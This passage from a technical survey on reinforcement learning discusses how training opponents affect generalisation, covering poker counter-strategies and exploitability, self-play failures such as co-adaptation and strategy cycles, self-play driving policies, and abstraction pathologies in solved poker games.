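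Five of the seven targets approximate an equilibrium: the older PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 and the newer S1239, S1399 and S2298. A60 and A80 are failed experiments with large weaknesses. The table shows how much the player in each row wins per hand, in millibets (thousandths of a small bet). Bold type marks each counter-strategy's result against its own target.

| | PsOpti4 | PsOpti6 | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | S2298 | CFR5 | Average |
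|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter to PsOpti4 | **137** | −163 | −227 | −231 | −106 | −85 | −144 | −210 | −129 |
| Counter to PsOpti6 | −79 | **330** | −68 | −89 | −36 | −23 | −48 | −97 | −14 |
| Counter to A60 | −442 | −499 | **2,170** | −701 | −359 | −305 | −377 | −620 | −142 |
| Counter to A80 | −312 | −281 | −557 | **1,048** | −251 | −231 | −266 | −331 | −148 |
| Counter to S1239 | −20 | 105 | −89 | −42 | **106** | 91 | −32 | −87 | 3 |
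| Counter to S1399 | −43 | 38 | −48 | −77 | 75 | **118** | −46 | −109 | −11 |
| Counter to S2298 | −39 | 51 | −50 | −26 | 42 | 50 | **33** | −41 | 2 |
| CFR5 (near-equilibrium) | 36 | 123 | 93 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 17 | 0 | 56 |

Every counter-strategy beat its target. The one for PsOpti4 won 137 millibets per hand from it, while the previous best against that program was 75. But it lost an average of 129 per hand against the whole field, including PsOpti4. Results involving PsOpti4 or PsOpti6 are accurate to about 20 millibets per hand, and the others to about 2.

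The counter-strategies lost 42 of their 49 pairings with programs they were not built to beat. The two that won the most from their own targets also lost the most to the other programs. The counter to A60 lost an average of 472 per hand to those programs, and the counter to A80 lost 318. Winning so much from one target probably required play that was far from sound, which other programs could exploit.

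The seven exceptions all belong to the counters to S1239, S1399 and S2298, which beat PsOpti6 or one another's targets. Even these counters won less when the opponent changed slightly. S1239 and S1399 come from the same algorithm and abstraction, and differ only in how many iterations the algorithm ran. Against S1239, its own counter won 106, while the counter to S1399 won 75, about 30 per cent less.

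Some of these losses may come from step 3, because the counter-strategies assume that a target will call in any situation where its play has not been observed. A reinforcement learner has no better information about situations that never arose in training. Johanson and colleagues' remedy, the restricted Nash response, wins slightly less against the target but loses much less to other opponents.

### Training against a perfect opponent

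Training against even a perfect opponent can leave an agent unprepared for new ones. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy earns zero on average against the uniform equilibrium policy. "Always rock" is therefore a best response to it, and an agent could finish training with that policy.

In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) tested this in a game whose optimal play was already known. An attacker tries to move pieces up a board with levels 0 to $K$. On each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one, and the pieces in the other move up a level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches level $K$, and the defender wins by destroying all the pieces.

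If the defender chose by tossing a coin, a piece at level $i$ would reach the top with probability $2^{-(K-i)}$. Take this as the piece's value. With $n_i$ pieces at level $i$, the position is worth

$$\phi = \sum_{i=0}^{K} n_i\,2^{-(K-i)}$$

When $\phi$ is below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the more valuable set each turn. The surviving set is then worth less than ½, so its value stays below 1 even after it doubles when the pieces move up. A piece at the top would be worth 1 on its own, so no piece can reach the top. The more valuable set may have fewer pieces. With $K = 3$, one piece at level 2 is worth ½ and two pieces at level 0 are worth ¼ together, so the defender should destroy the single piece.

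An optimal attacker divides the pieces into two sets as equal in value as possible. Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against this attacker in games with between 5 and 25 levels and a starting value of 0.95, then tested them against an attacker that puts only 10 to 40 per cent of the value in the smaller set. In theory this second attacker is easier to beat, but the defenders did clearly worse against it.

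This may be because the defender learns nothing about comparing sets when the optimal attacker splits a position evenly. If the attacker divides a position worth 0.95 into two sets worth 0.475 each, the next position is worth 0.95 whichever set the defender destroys. If the sets are worth 0.57 and 0.38, destroying the first leaves a position worth 0.76, but destroying the second leaves one worth 1.14, from which an attacker can force a win. A defender that has practised mainly on even splits has had little training in the choices that decide the game when splits are uneven. When the researchers looked for simple rules that the network had learnt, they found that it sometimes destroyed an empty set and let a lone piece advance. It made this mistake more often in games with more levels.

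Defenders that trained alongside a learning attacker did noticeably better against the uneven attacker, over eight random seeds, although they had never met it either. A learning attacker presumably makes many poor splits before it finds good ones, which gives the defender practice at comparing unequal sets. Similarly, the language model in *MARSHAL* that trained against a fixed expert transferred poorly, although it was better than its self-play counterpart at tic-tac-toe, the training game.

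### A fighting-game agent with one move

In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents to play the character Ryu in Street Fighter II against a weak opponent, the game's own computer player, which also played Ryu. They wanted to know how often an agent should make a decision in a game that runs at 60 frames a second. Some agents decided at fixed intervals, some at random intervals, and some learnt how long to hold each action.

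Each agent trained for 10 million steps. The researchers then tested it in 100 games against Ryu and in 20 games against each of 11 characters it had never fought. The last column shows the average win rate against those 11.

| Frames between decisions | Wins against Ryu | Wins against unseen characters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 4 | 74% | 14% |
| Fixed, 8 | 89% | 11% |
| Fixed, 16 | 100% | 7% |
| Fixed, 60 | 100% | 10% |
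| Random, 4 to 8 | 79% | 7% |
| Random, 4 to 16 | 80% | 33% |
| Learnt, 4 to 8 | 77% | 22% |
| Learnt, 4 to 16 | 83% | 25% |
| Learnt, 4 to 16 or 32 | 100% | 22% |

An agent that made only one decision a second still beat Ryu every time. The researchers found that the agents tended to repeat the same few actions, mainly one special move, which the computer-controlled Ryu could not counter. An agent that decides less often finds such a trick more easily. Other characters could counter it, and against the six hardest, the agent won none of its 20 games in 39 of the 54 pairings of agent and character.

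The unseen characters are generally harder opponents than Ryu, but difficulty does not explain these results. When trained from scratch against any one character, an agent of the last type in the table could reach a 100 per cent win rate against that character. Each computer player seems to have its own weakness, and a trick that works on one often fails on another. However, the experiment changes the opponent's appearance and attacks as well as its policy, and the agent sees only the screen.

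A further 2 million steps of training against a new character helped only in some cases. It took one agent's win rate against Blanka from 5 to 100 per cent, but left it at 5 per cent against Sagat and 10 per cent against Bison. When the researchers trained an agent against the characters one after another, it replaced one favourite special move with another as the opponent changed.

### Fixed and varied opponents compared

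Other recent experiments hold the game constant and vary the training opponents. Li and colleagues trained eight learning algorithms in StarCraft II battles under three conditions: against the built-in opponent, against another algorithm that was learning at the same time, and against a mixture of nine fixed opponents. They matched agents from the last two conditions against those trained on the built-in opponent, so that both sides faced opponents they had not met in training. The agents trained against learning or mixed opponents won more often, and those trained against a learning opponent did slightly better than those trained against the mixture.

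In one of the four scenarios, with eight soldiers on each side, agents trained only against the built-in opponent reached a 100 per cent win rate against it, while agents with mixed training finished slightly lower. The mixed group learnt to win faster in three of the four scenarios, but the built-in opponent was one of its nine training opponents, so this did not test the agents against an opponent they had not met.

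Which opponents an agent trains against can matter more than how many. In *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, played a text-based strategy game against scripted bots. After every four games, a stronger model read the records and wrote a short handbook of advice, which the player received in its prompt. The players' weights never changed. The table shows how many of 80 games each player won against eight language models it had not trained against, using the handbooks from the third and sixth rounds.

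| Training opponent | Luna, round 3 | Luna, round 6 | Haiku, round 3 | Haiku, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive bot | 58 | 63 | 20 | 28 |
| Rush bot | 63 | 44 | 24 | 8 |
| All four bots | 50 | 50 | 22 | 20 |
| Economy bot | 32 | 23 | 12 | 24 |
| Random bot | 34 | 19 | 11 | 4 |

The game has three basic types of unit. Marauders beat soldiers, strikers beat marauders, and soldiers beat strikers. The Defensive bot builds only soldiers, so the handbook recommended marauders, which also worked against many of the language models. The Economy bot builds only marauders, and the handbook recommended strikers. Luna lost its first four training games against the Economy bot and won the next twenty. In the test, 83 per cent of the hits by Luna's basic units were against types they were badly suited to fight.

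Luna's decline after training against the Rush bot shows what can happen when an opponent becomes too easy to beat. Luna won every training game from the second round on, so the handbook's author had no defeats to learn from. The handbook's recommended limit on workers drifted from 8 or 9 up to between 20 and 24, which weakened the army. The test opponents were strong enough to exploit this, unlike the Rush bot.

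Training on all four bots was never the best option, but it was never one of the two worst. A developer who cannot tell in advance which bot will provide training that transfers might reasonably choose all four. However, Artiles and colleagues ran each condition only once per player, so the exact ranking might change if the experiment were repeated.

An agent trained against one fixed opponent sometimes plays worse, even against that opponent, than an agent trained more broadly. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, studied a four-player card game in which an average player wins 25 per cent of the time. An agent trained only against a rule-based program called Smart won 37.8 per cent of its games against three copies of Smart, while an agent trained by self-play won 43.5 per cent against the same opponents. This could not happen with unlimited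 training, because the first agent would learn a best response to Smart, and no other policy can do better against Smart than that. Patwa suggests that playing against Smart kept leading the agent into the same narrow part of the game, so it explored too little. A simpler possible explanation is that the self-play agent had several times as much data from the same number of games, because it learnt from all four seats instead of one. The result comes from a single training run of each kind.

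Training against a narrow set of opponents can sometimes be enough. Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained an agent for the card game Indian Rummy against two weak rule-based programs. The agent then won 53.9 per cent of its games against the strongest available program, which it had not faced in reinforcement learning. Against the two training opponents, the agent wins about 68 per cent of its games and the strongest program wins about 60. Against a copy of itself, the strongest program would win 50 per cent by symmetry. The agent's lead over that program's win rate therefore falls from about 7 points against the training opponents to 4 against the new one, a generalisation gap of only 3 or 4 points.

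The agent first learnt to imitate 10,000 games that the strongest program had played against itself. Without this head start it still won 52.4 per cent, in a single run. The choice of opponents explains more of the result. They can be ranked from weak to strong, with no weaker program beating a stronger one, and they play in similar ways. Much of rummy also consists of arranging one's own cards, and each new deal gives the agent varied practice whoever the opponent is. Mohan did not test the agent against people or against programs with a very different style.

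### When to train against one opponent

A fixed opponent is useful at the start of a project. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) recommends simple scripted attackers for a first working version, because an opponent that never changes makes faults in the learning system easier to find. It then advises developers to move on to varied and adaptive attackers.

Training against one fixed opponent is also the right choice when the agent will face that opponent. In *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020), a policy trained against one known opponent scored about 228 against it, while a policy trained on an even mixture of three scored about 208. *PoolFlip* (2025), a simulated security game, uses a specialist defender's score as the upper limit for other methods.

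An agent trained against fixed opponents can fail when an opponent changes after training. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) tested this in CAGE Challenge 2, a network-defence contest with two known attack programs, one that went straight for its target and one that searched the network step by step. An entry from Cardiff had a separate specialist for each attacker and a rule for choosing between them. Against the original attackers, its total score was slightly better than that of any other agent in the paper. King and colleagues then altered the attackers so that each had a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing on each turn. Against the slowed searching attacker, Cardiff's rule chose the wrong specialist, and the entry's score worsened by as much as 1,982 per cent. King and colleagues' own agent, a single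 policy trained against both attackers, scored about as well as before or better. It also represented the network differently, so the training opponents may not explain the whole difference.

The poker table allows a rough calculation of how sure a developer needs to be. Suppose the opponent is PsOpti4 with probability $q$, and otherwise any of the other seven programs with equal probability. The counter to PsOpti4 wins 137 from its target and loses an average of 167 to the others, while CFR5 wins 36 and 59. The counter-strategy earns more if

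$$137q - 167(1-q) > 36q + 59(1-q)$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 0.69. For A60, whose counter-strategy wins 2,170 per hand, a probability of just over 0.20 is enough.

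## Training by self-play

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, which gives the learning algorithm a much stronger signal than a far weaker opponent would. By Elo's formula, an agent rated 800 points above its opponent already scores 99 per cent, and improving by another 100 points would raise its score by only 0.4 percentage points. Against an equal opponent, the same improvement would raise it by 14 percentage points. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, therefore consider self-play well suited to games in which a single rating decides who wins.

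Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its latest opponent has also improved against everyone else. This assumption can fail in three ways. Two players that learn together can adapt to each other's habits. Policies can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Two similar players may also never create some of the situations that a different opponent would.

These failures show up in different tests. An agent that has adapted to its partner's habits does badly with agents from other training runs, while an agent that keeps cycling through the same strategies loses to some of its earlier versions. Situations missing from training are harder to detect, because the earlier versions and the agents from other runs may all avoid them too.

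### Adapting to one partner

Suppose two agents train together and one of them always attacks on the left. The other does best by keeping its whole army on the left, but it would then lose immediately to a new opponent that attacked on the right. The usual chart of win rates during training doesn't reveal this weakness, because two equally matched players each win about half their games whether they are both strong or both weak. Lanctot and colleagues exposed the problem in laser tag by pairing agents from separate training runs.

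*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes a severe case. In the game, two players move around a 10 × 10 grid for 250 steps and claim each tile they step on. A player can also spend a step locking a tile so that the opponent cannot take it. Whoever holds more tiles at the end wins. Singh trained two separate networks against each other with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, and tested one of them against a player that moved at random.

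The first version won only 26.8 per cent of these test games after 84,000 episodes, because of five faults in the implementation, including a bonus for locked tiles that outweighed every other reward. With the faults corrected, the agent won 73.5 per cent after 8,000 episodes. By episode 12,000 its win rate had fallen to 21.6 per cent against the random player but stayed near 50 per cent against its training partner.

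To fix this, Singh replaced the partner with the random player in 20 per cent of episodes. After 12,000 episodes, agents trained this way won an average of 77.1 per cent of games against the random player over ten runs, with a range of 55.7 to 93.9 per cent. Because the agents had trained against the random player, this score does not show how well they would play against an opponent they had not met. The collapse to 21.6 per cent also comes from a single run. Singh's significance test treats that figure as fixed, although another run without the random player might have ended well above or below it.

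Mixing in a random opponent was also not enough by itself. In one variation, Singh kept the random episodes but stopped scaling the network's inputs to a common range. The agent's win rate reached 97 to 100 per cent in self-play but finished at 12.6 per cent against the random player. Singh again blames co-adaptation, but the agent had met the random player in about a fifth of its training, so it may have failed to learn in some more basic way.

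The cause of the original collapse is also uncertain. Singh describes the two agents as having reached a Nash equilibrium between narrow policies. It cannot have been an equilibrium of the contest itself, because an equilibrium policy would win at least about half its games against any opponent. However, the agents were also rewarded for locks, earning half a point for each new one and only one point for a win, so some of the decline may have come from agents collecting locks at the expense of territory.

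### Going round in circles

Rock-paper-scissors shows the second problem in its simplest form. Suppose the first policy always plays rock, and each new policy is a best response to the last.

| Round | New policy | Payoff against the previous policy | Payoff against the policy before that | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always paper | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | Always scissors | 1 | −1 | 1 |
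| 3 | Always rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | Always paper | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Each new policy wins every game against its predecessor, so every round looks like progress, but exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value. From the second round on, each new policy loses every game against the policy from two rounds earlier.

Learning in smaller steps does not necessarily help. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc and agent $v$ earns the following against agent $w$:

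$$\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$$

Against an opponent at (1, 0), the payoff is $-v_2$, so an agent that starts at the same point gains by moving straight down. A small step of length $\eta$ takes it to (1, $-\eta$), where it beats its previous version by $\eta$. Each later step is also at right angles to the line from the centre to the agent, so the agent travels round the disc. After a quarter turn it beats its original version by about 1, after half a turn it draws, and after three-quarters of a turn it loses by about 1. It also drifts slowly away from the centre, the only point that no opponent can beat.

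Most games combine real progress with some circularity. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part, where the payoff is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and a cyclic part, where each agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole set of opponents.

Suppose A beats B by 4, B beats C by 4, and A beats C by 2. If each agent's rating is its average payoff against all three agents, itself included, the ratings are 2, 0 and −2. The differences between ratings give margins of 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 4 for A over C. Subtracting these from the actual margins leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 2.

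Self-play would still succeed in this example, since A beats both of the others. The cyclic part causes trouble only where it is large enough to reverse a result. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are transitive but not additive, meaning that better players beat worse ones, but the margins do not follow from differences in rating.

Cycles nevertheless exist in enormous numbers. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, using players that each signal an identifying number through their opening moves. Both players then look up the pair of numbers in a table that lists who should win, and play to bring about that result. The table can contain any pattern, including one long cycle. Go players can send at least 1,000 binary signals before the result is settled, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies.

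Nobody trying to win would play like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to become rarer among very strong players and very weak ones. They picture this as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling at that level. They sampled about 1,000 agents per game, mostly search programs of varying strength, and found this shape in the real games they examined, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board. The samples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible policies, so the shape remains a hypothesis for full-sized games.

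The researchers then simulated learning within these samples. At each step, they added the weakest agent that beat the current training pool on average, and removed the oldest member. With small pools, learning cycled in all the real games, but above a certain pool size it almost always reached the strongest agents. No pool was large enough in the disc game. A pool of one was enough in a game where ratings alone determine the results. A learner that starts out strong, for instance from imitating experts, should meet fewer cycles and need less variety in its pool.

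In some games, the variety of strategies does not shrink as players get stronger. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their coins among several areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that train against pools of earlier agents, using the same amount of training for each. Self-play did worst when it was represented by only its final agent and the other methods by their whole pools. When the researchers included every agent that self-play had produced, it still came last in a related game, but in Blotto it slightly outperformed two of the three other methods, so self-play had produced useful policies there and then replaced them.

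### Situations that never arise

An agent can also become narrow without cycling or picking up habits peculiar to one partner. Suppose it plays a certain opening once in every 1,000 games. Its opponent is a copy that does the same, so the agent gets to practise the reply about 1,000 times in a million games. If the agent learns that the opening is bad and plays it only once in a million games, its copy does too, and the agent gets almost no practice at the reply. It can then forget the correct reply, even though that reply may be the only reason the opening is bad.

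*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar narrowing in the training of simulated drivers. As the drivers improved, orderly traffic came to dominate the training data. The researchers discarded up to 80 per cent of the data, keeping the moments when an action turned out much better or worse than expected. This concentrates learning on rare events, but the drivers still cannot learn from events that never occur in training.

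Straka and colleagues tried to preserve old knowledge in their agent for the strategy game Generals.io by keeping a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates and using the averaged network to play. They suggest that this network retains the ability to handle opponents that the latest version no longer faces. In three large training runs, the averaged network beat the latest version at every check from update 4,000 on, by a mean of 65 Elo points. Averaging also smooths out the noise of individual updates, and these matches do not show which effect caused the improvement.

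Very strong programs can still have weaknesses. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2 that learnt mainly by self-play. Superhuman Go programs also turned out to have a blind spot that weaker players can exploit.

### When self-play agents do well against outsiders

Some self-play agents cope with unfamiliar players. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) describes a task in which two drones and two observers work together to catch moving targets, with the observers spotting targets for the drones. LeRoy and Kolb trained the four agents side by side, each with its own PPO learner, and compared this method with two other forms of training. In each test episode, they replaced one of the four with an agent trained by a different algorithm.

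| Training | Average score with training partners | Average score with one new partner |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent learners | 125 | 129 |
| Partners rotated among three algorithms | 153 | 175 |
| One shared policy for each role | −4 | 6 |

The independent learners did as well with a new partner as with their old ones. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that partners who keep changing as they learn prevent an agent from relying on any fixed habit. The test was mild, since each remaining agent still had two familiar teammates and there was only one kind of newcomer. The game may also need little coordination with particular partners, like the apple-gathering game in which Lanctot and colleagues found almost no loss. Rotating partners gave higher averages, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard deviations for these two methods were between 142 and 180 points, so a real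 benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Exploitability is a much stricter test, because it covers every possible opponent. Rudolph and colleagues computed it exactly for five games with hidden information, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, three general-purpose policy gradient methods in self-play matched or outperformed four specialised methods, most of them built on algorithms that provably converge to an equilibrium. The researchers caution that four of the five games resemble one another, and that they tested only one version of each rival approach.

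The settings may explain why earlier studies had found self-play so unreliable. Rudolph and colleagues gave the policy gradient methods a larger entropy bonus than is usual in single-agent problems. This is a form of regularisation, a term added to the objective to restrain what the agent learns. It rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, and its size depends on a coefficient $\alpha$. If action $a$ has an expected payoff of $q(a)$, the best policy under this objective is

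$$\pi(a) \propto e^{q(a)/\alpha}$$

Against the earlier opponent, who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the ordinary best response is always paper, which has an exploitability of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the response is to play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of about 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25, which has an exploitability of only 0.09. After three more rounds of responding to the latest policy, exploitability falls to 0.03, and the policies spiral in towards the equilibrium. If $\alpha$ is below about 0.58, the bonus is too weak and the policies keep circling.

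In most games the equilibrium is not uniformly random, so a large bonus leads to a policy that is only near the equilibrium. Developers therefore often reduce the bonus during training, as Straka and colleagues did. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that one policy gradient method in self-play approaches such a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last.

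Exact measurement is not possible in larger games, so the evidence comes from matches. The Generals.io agent trained only against its current self, with an entropy bonus, and was rewarded only for winning or losing. Straka and colleagues then entered it on the game's public ladder for two months, long enough for regular opponents to look for weaknesses. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, including 69.6 per cent of those against the highest-rated group of human players. The same basic method does not always succeed. An earlier agent for the same game, trained by self-play with only this reward, developed an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit.

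Stratego is a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained by self-play that reached a level far above the best humans for a few thousand dollars. The program also searches ahead during play, so its strength does not come from self-play alone.

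No equilibrium guarantee applies to driving, because road users are not in a two-sided contest. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes have come in variants of zero-sum games. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues nevertheless trained a single driving policy entirely by self-play, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with up to 150 road users in each simulated world. They varied the maps, the type of vehicle and the weight each driver gave to different rewards. Some drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. All the drivers used the same policy, but they behaved differently and could not see each other's settings.

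Without further training, this policy outperformed the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. In 44,097 scenarios on one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions, of which the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. The other traffic in the benchmarks followed programmed rules or the recorded paths of human drivers, so the policy never faced people who reacted to it. The rewards also settled many conventions in advance by encouraging drivers to keep to their lanes and stop at red lights.

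Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), that figure comes from a self-play evaluation. The second study took the same broad approach but could not match the original performance. Other researchers keep self-play drivers close to a reference model or to recorded human behaviour, using methods described in *TerraZero* (2026). *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses a small amount of human data to make self-play drivers act more like people.

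The large successes had far more training and more varied conditions than the agent that collapsed. The driving policy learnt from over a trillion state transitions, and Generals.io generates a new map for each game. The Territory Paint Wars agents played for 3 million steps from the same two starting squares, with a small entropy bonus. These projects differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature matters most. A developer with a small budget can still use a larger entropy bonus, randomised starts and, as Singh recommends, regular tests against an outside player, provided that this player stays out of training.

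## Solving a simplified version of the game

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least the game's value against any opponent, so computing one could avoid the problem of choosing training opponents. But the guarantee holds only in the game that was solved, which for a large game is usually a simplified version called an abstraction. Poker programs built this way have lost heavily to opponents that look for their weaknesses.

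In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, which gives the game about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Johanson (2016) calculates in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* that storing one policy, with a byte for each action probability, would take 5 × 10¹³⁵ yottabytes. Developers usually build a smaller game that resembles the real one instead, solve it, and then translate each real situation into the smaller game to look up an action. These smaller games have around 10¹⁴ situations, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

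Let $\Sigma'$ be the set of opponent policies that are possible in the abstraction, and $v'$ the abstraction's value. The solver finds a policy $\pi'$ such that

$$u(\pi',\sigma) \ge v' \quad \text{for every } \sigma \text{ in } \Sigma'$$

A real opponent can also use policies outside $\Sigma'$, which the inequality does not cover. The restricted opponent inside the abstraction is in effect a training opponent, and the solver can overfit to it.

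### Merging hands and removing bets

Card abstraction sorts hands into groups, called buckets, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way. Some hands can be grouped without losing accuracy. Before any public cards appear, for example, the ace and king of hearts are equivalent to the ace and king of spades. Large games also require grouping hands that are only similar, often by their average chance of winning over all the cards still to come. A middling pair and an unfinished flush can have the same average, but the pair will probably stay middling, while the flush will end up either very strong or nearly worthless. A program that puts them in the same bucket cannot bet differently with them.

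Betting abstraction removes most bet sizes, leaving perhaps only a pot-sized bet and a bet of all remaining chips. If an opponent bets another amount, the solved game has no reply to it. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that older programs rounded the bet, treating $150 as $200, for instance. Suppose the pot holds $100 and the opponent bets $150. If there is no more betting, a player who calls must win 150/400, or 37.5 per cent, of the time to break even. Against a $200 bet, the figure is 200/500, or 40 per cent. A program that rounds up may therefore fold hands it should call with, and it has the wrong pot size for the rest of the hand. An opponent can choose bet sizes that make these errors as costly as possible.

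### Worst-case losses in limit hold'em

For years nobody could measure how much abstraction weakened a program in a full-sized game. Limit hold'em fixes the bet sizes, so programs for it need only card abstraction. But even there, an ordinary best-response calculation visits every state of the game, which would take ten years at three billion states a second. In 2011, *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, by Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, cut this to 76 days of processor time, or about a day on 72 processors.

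The method goes through the public situations, meaning the bets and the face-up cards, and handles all of a player's possible hands together at each one. This avoids looking up the opponent's policy again for every hand. Sorting the hands by strength speeds up the comparison at the end of a game, and treating equivalent suits as one makes the tree of public situations 21.5 times smaller. The results are still exact with all of these shortcuts.

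The researchers applied the method to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand, which in limit hold'em equal the millibets used earlier. The middle column shows each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
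| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |
| Always fold | – | 750 |

Professional players think a strong player should win at least 50 per hand, so even the least exploitable program could lose at more than 2.5 times that rate. Match results were a poor guide to how exploitable a program was. Rockhopper came out slightly ahead of Hyperborean.IRO but was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO, which did not aim for an equilibrium, was the second most exploitable of the seven programs, yet it won the competition's other event, for the highest total winnings. However, Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to win the full amount without knowing a program's whole policy in advance.

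They also found that more computation could make a program worse. As the solver ran, exploitability in the abstract game kept falling, but exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, measured this in two abstractions of equal size. In one, exploitability in the real game fell to 277 after 45 minutes and then rose to 305. In the other, it fell to 241 within an hour and then rose to 289. Both teams call this overfitting, and a developer who tracked only the abstract game would miss it.

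Even solving for slightly wrong payoffs could help. In the 2011 experiments, giving the winner of each hand a 7 per cent bonus during solving lowered the resulting policy's exploitability in the real game from 267 to 261. The researchers suggest that the bonus may mask some of the errors that abstraction causes.

### When a finer abstraction gives a worse policy

A larger abstraction, which merges fewer hands, can make the resulting policy more exploitable. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, using Leduc hold'em, a poker game with two kings, two queens and two jacks that is small enough to solve exactly. When neither player could tell a jack from a queen in the first round, the first player's policy had an exploitability of 272 millibets per hand. When both players could distinguish all three cards, it rose to 360. In a no-limit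 version of the game, exploitability rose from 238 with only all-in bets allowed to 373 when both players could also make a pot-sized bet.

Waugh and colleagues explain the cause with a small zero-sum game. The table shows the payoff to the row player.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player chooses B with probability $p$, its expected payoffs against columns a, b, c and d are $7$, $2+8p$, $8-3p$ and $6p$. In the full game, the highest payoff it can guarantee is about 5.33, at $p = 8/9$, where columns c and d give the same payoff. Suppose the abstraction leaves the column player only a and b. Any $p$ of at least 5/8 then guarantees 7, so all of these values are equilibrium strategies in the simplified game, including the correct 8/9. In the full game, the worst of them, $p = 5/8$, still guarantees 3.75.

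Adding column c makes the abstraction more accurate, but it leaves only one equilibrium, at $p = 6/11$, where b and c give the same payoff. This policy earns only 3.27 against d. Column c gives the row player a reason to choose A more often, but the abstraction still lacks d, the column where A does badly.

Giving the agent more options can also do harm. If the row player has only B and the column player has only c, the row player must choose B, which never earns less than 5 in the full game. If the row player can also choose A, it switches to A because A earns 8 against c, but A can earn as little as 0 in the full game. The agent is exploiting a weakness that the opponent has only in the simplified game.

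This effect was severe in Leduc hold'em. A player that saw all its cards, but trained against an opponent that had only a coarse view of its own cards, had an exploitability of 491. A player that could not see its own card in the first round, but trained against an unrestricted opponent, had an exploitability of only 219.

Waugh and colleagues prove that the pathology cannot occur if only the agent's side is abstract. Let $\Pi_1$ be the policies available to the agent in a coarse abstraction and $\Pi_2$ those in a finer one, so that $\Pi_2$ contains $\Pi_1$. With $\Sigma$ as the set of all opponent policies in the real game,

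$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_2}\min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} u(\pi,\sigma) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_1}\min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

because a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves a similar result for a newer formal model of card abstraction.

These pathologies seem less common in limit hold'em than in the toy game. In the 2011 study, larger abstractions consistently produced less exploitable strategies, including in two cases where one abstraction strictly refined another. Overfitting during solving was the more persistent problem there.

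### Training against an unrestricted best responder

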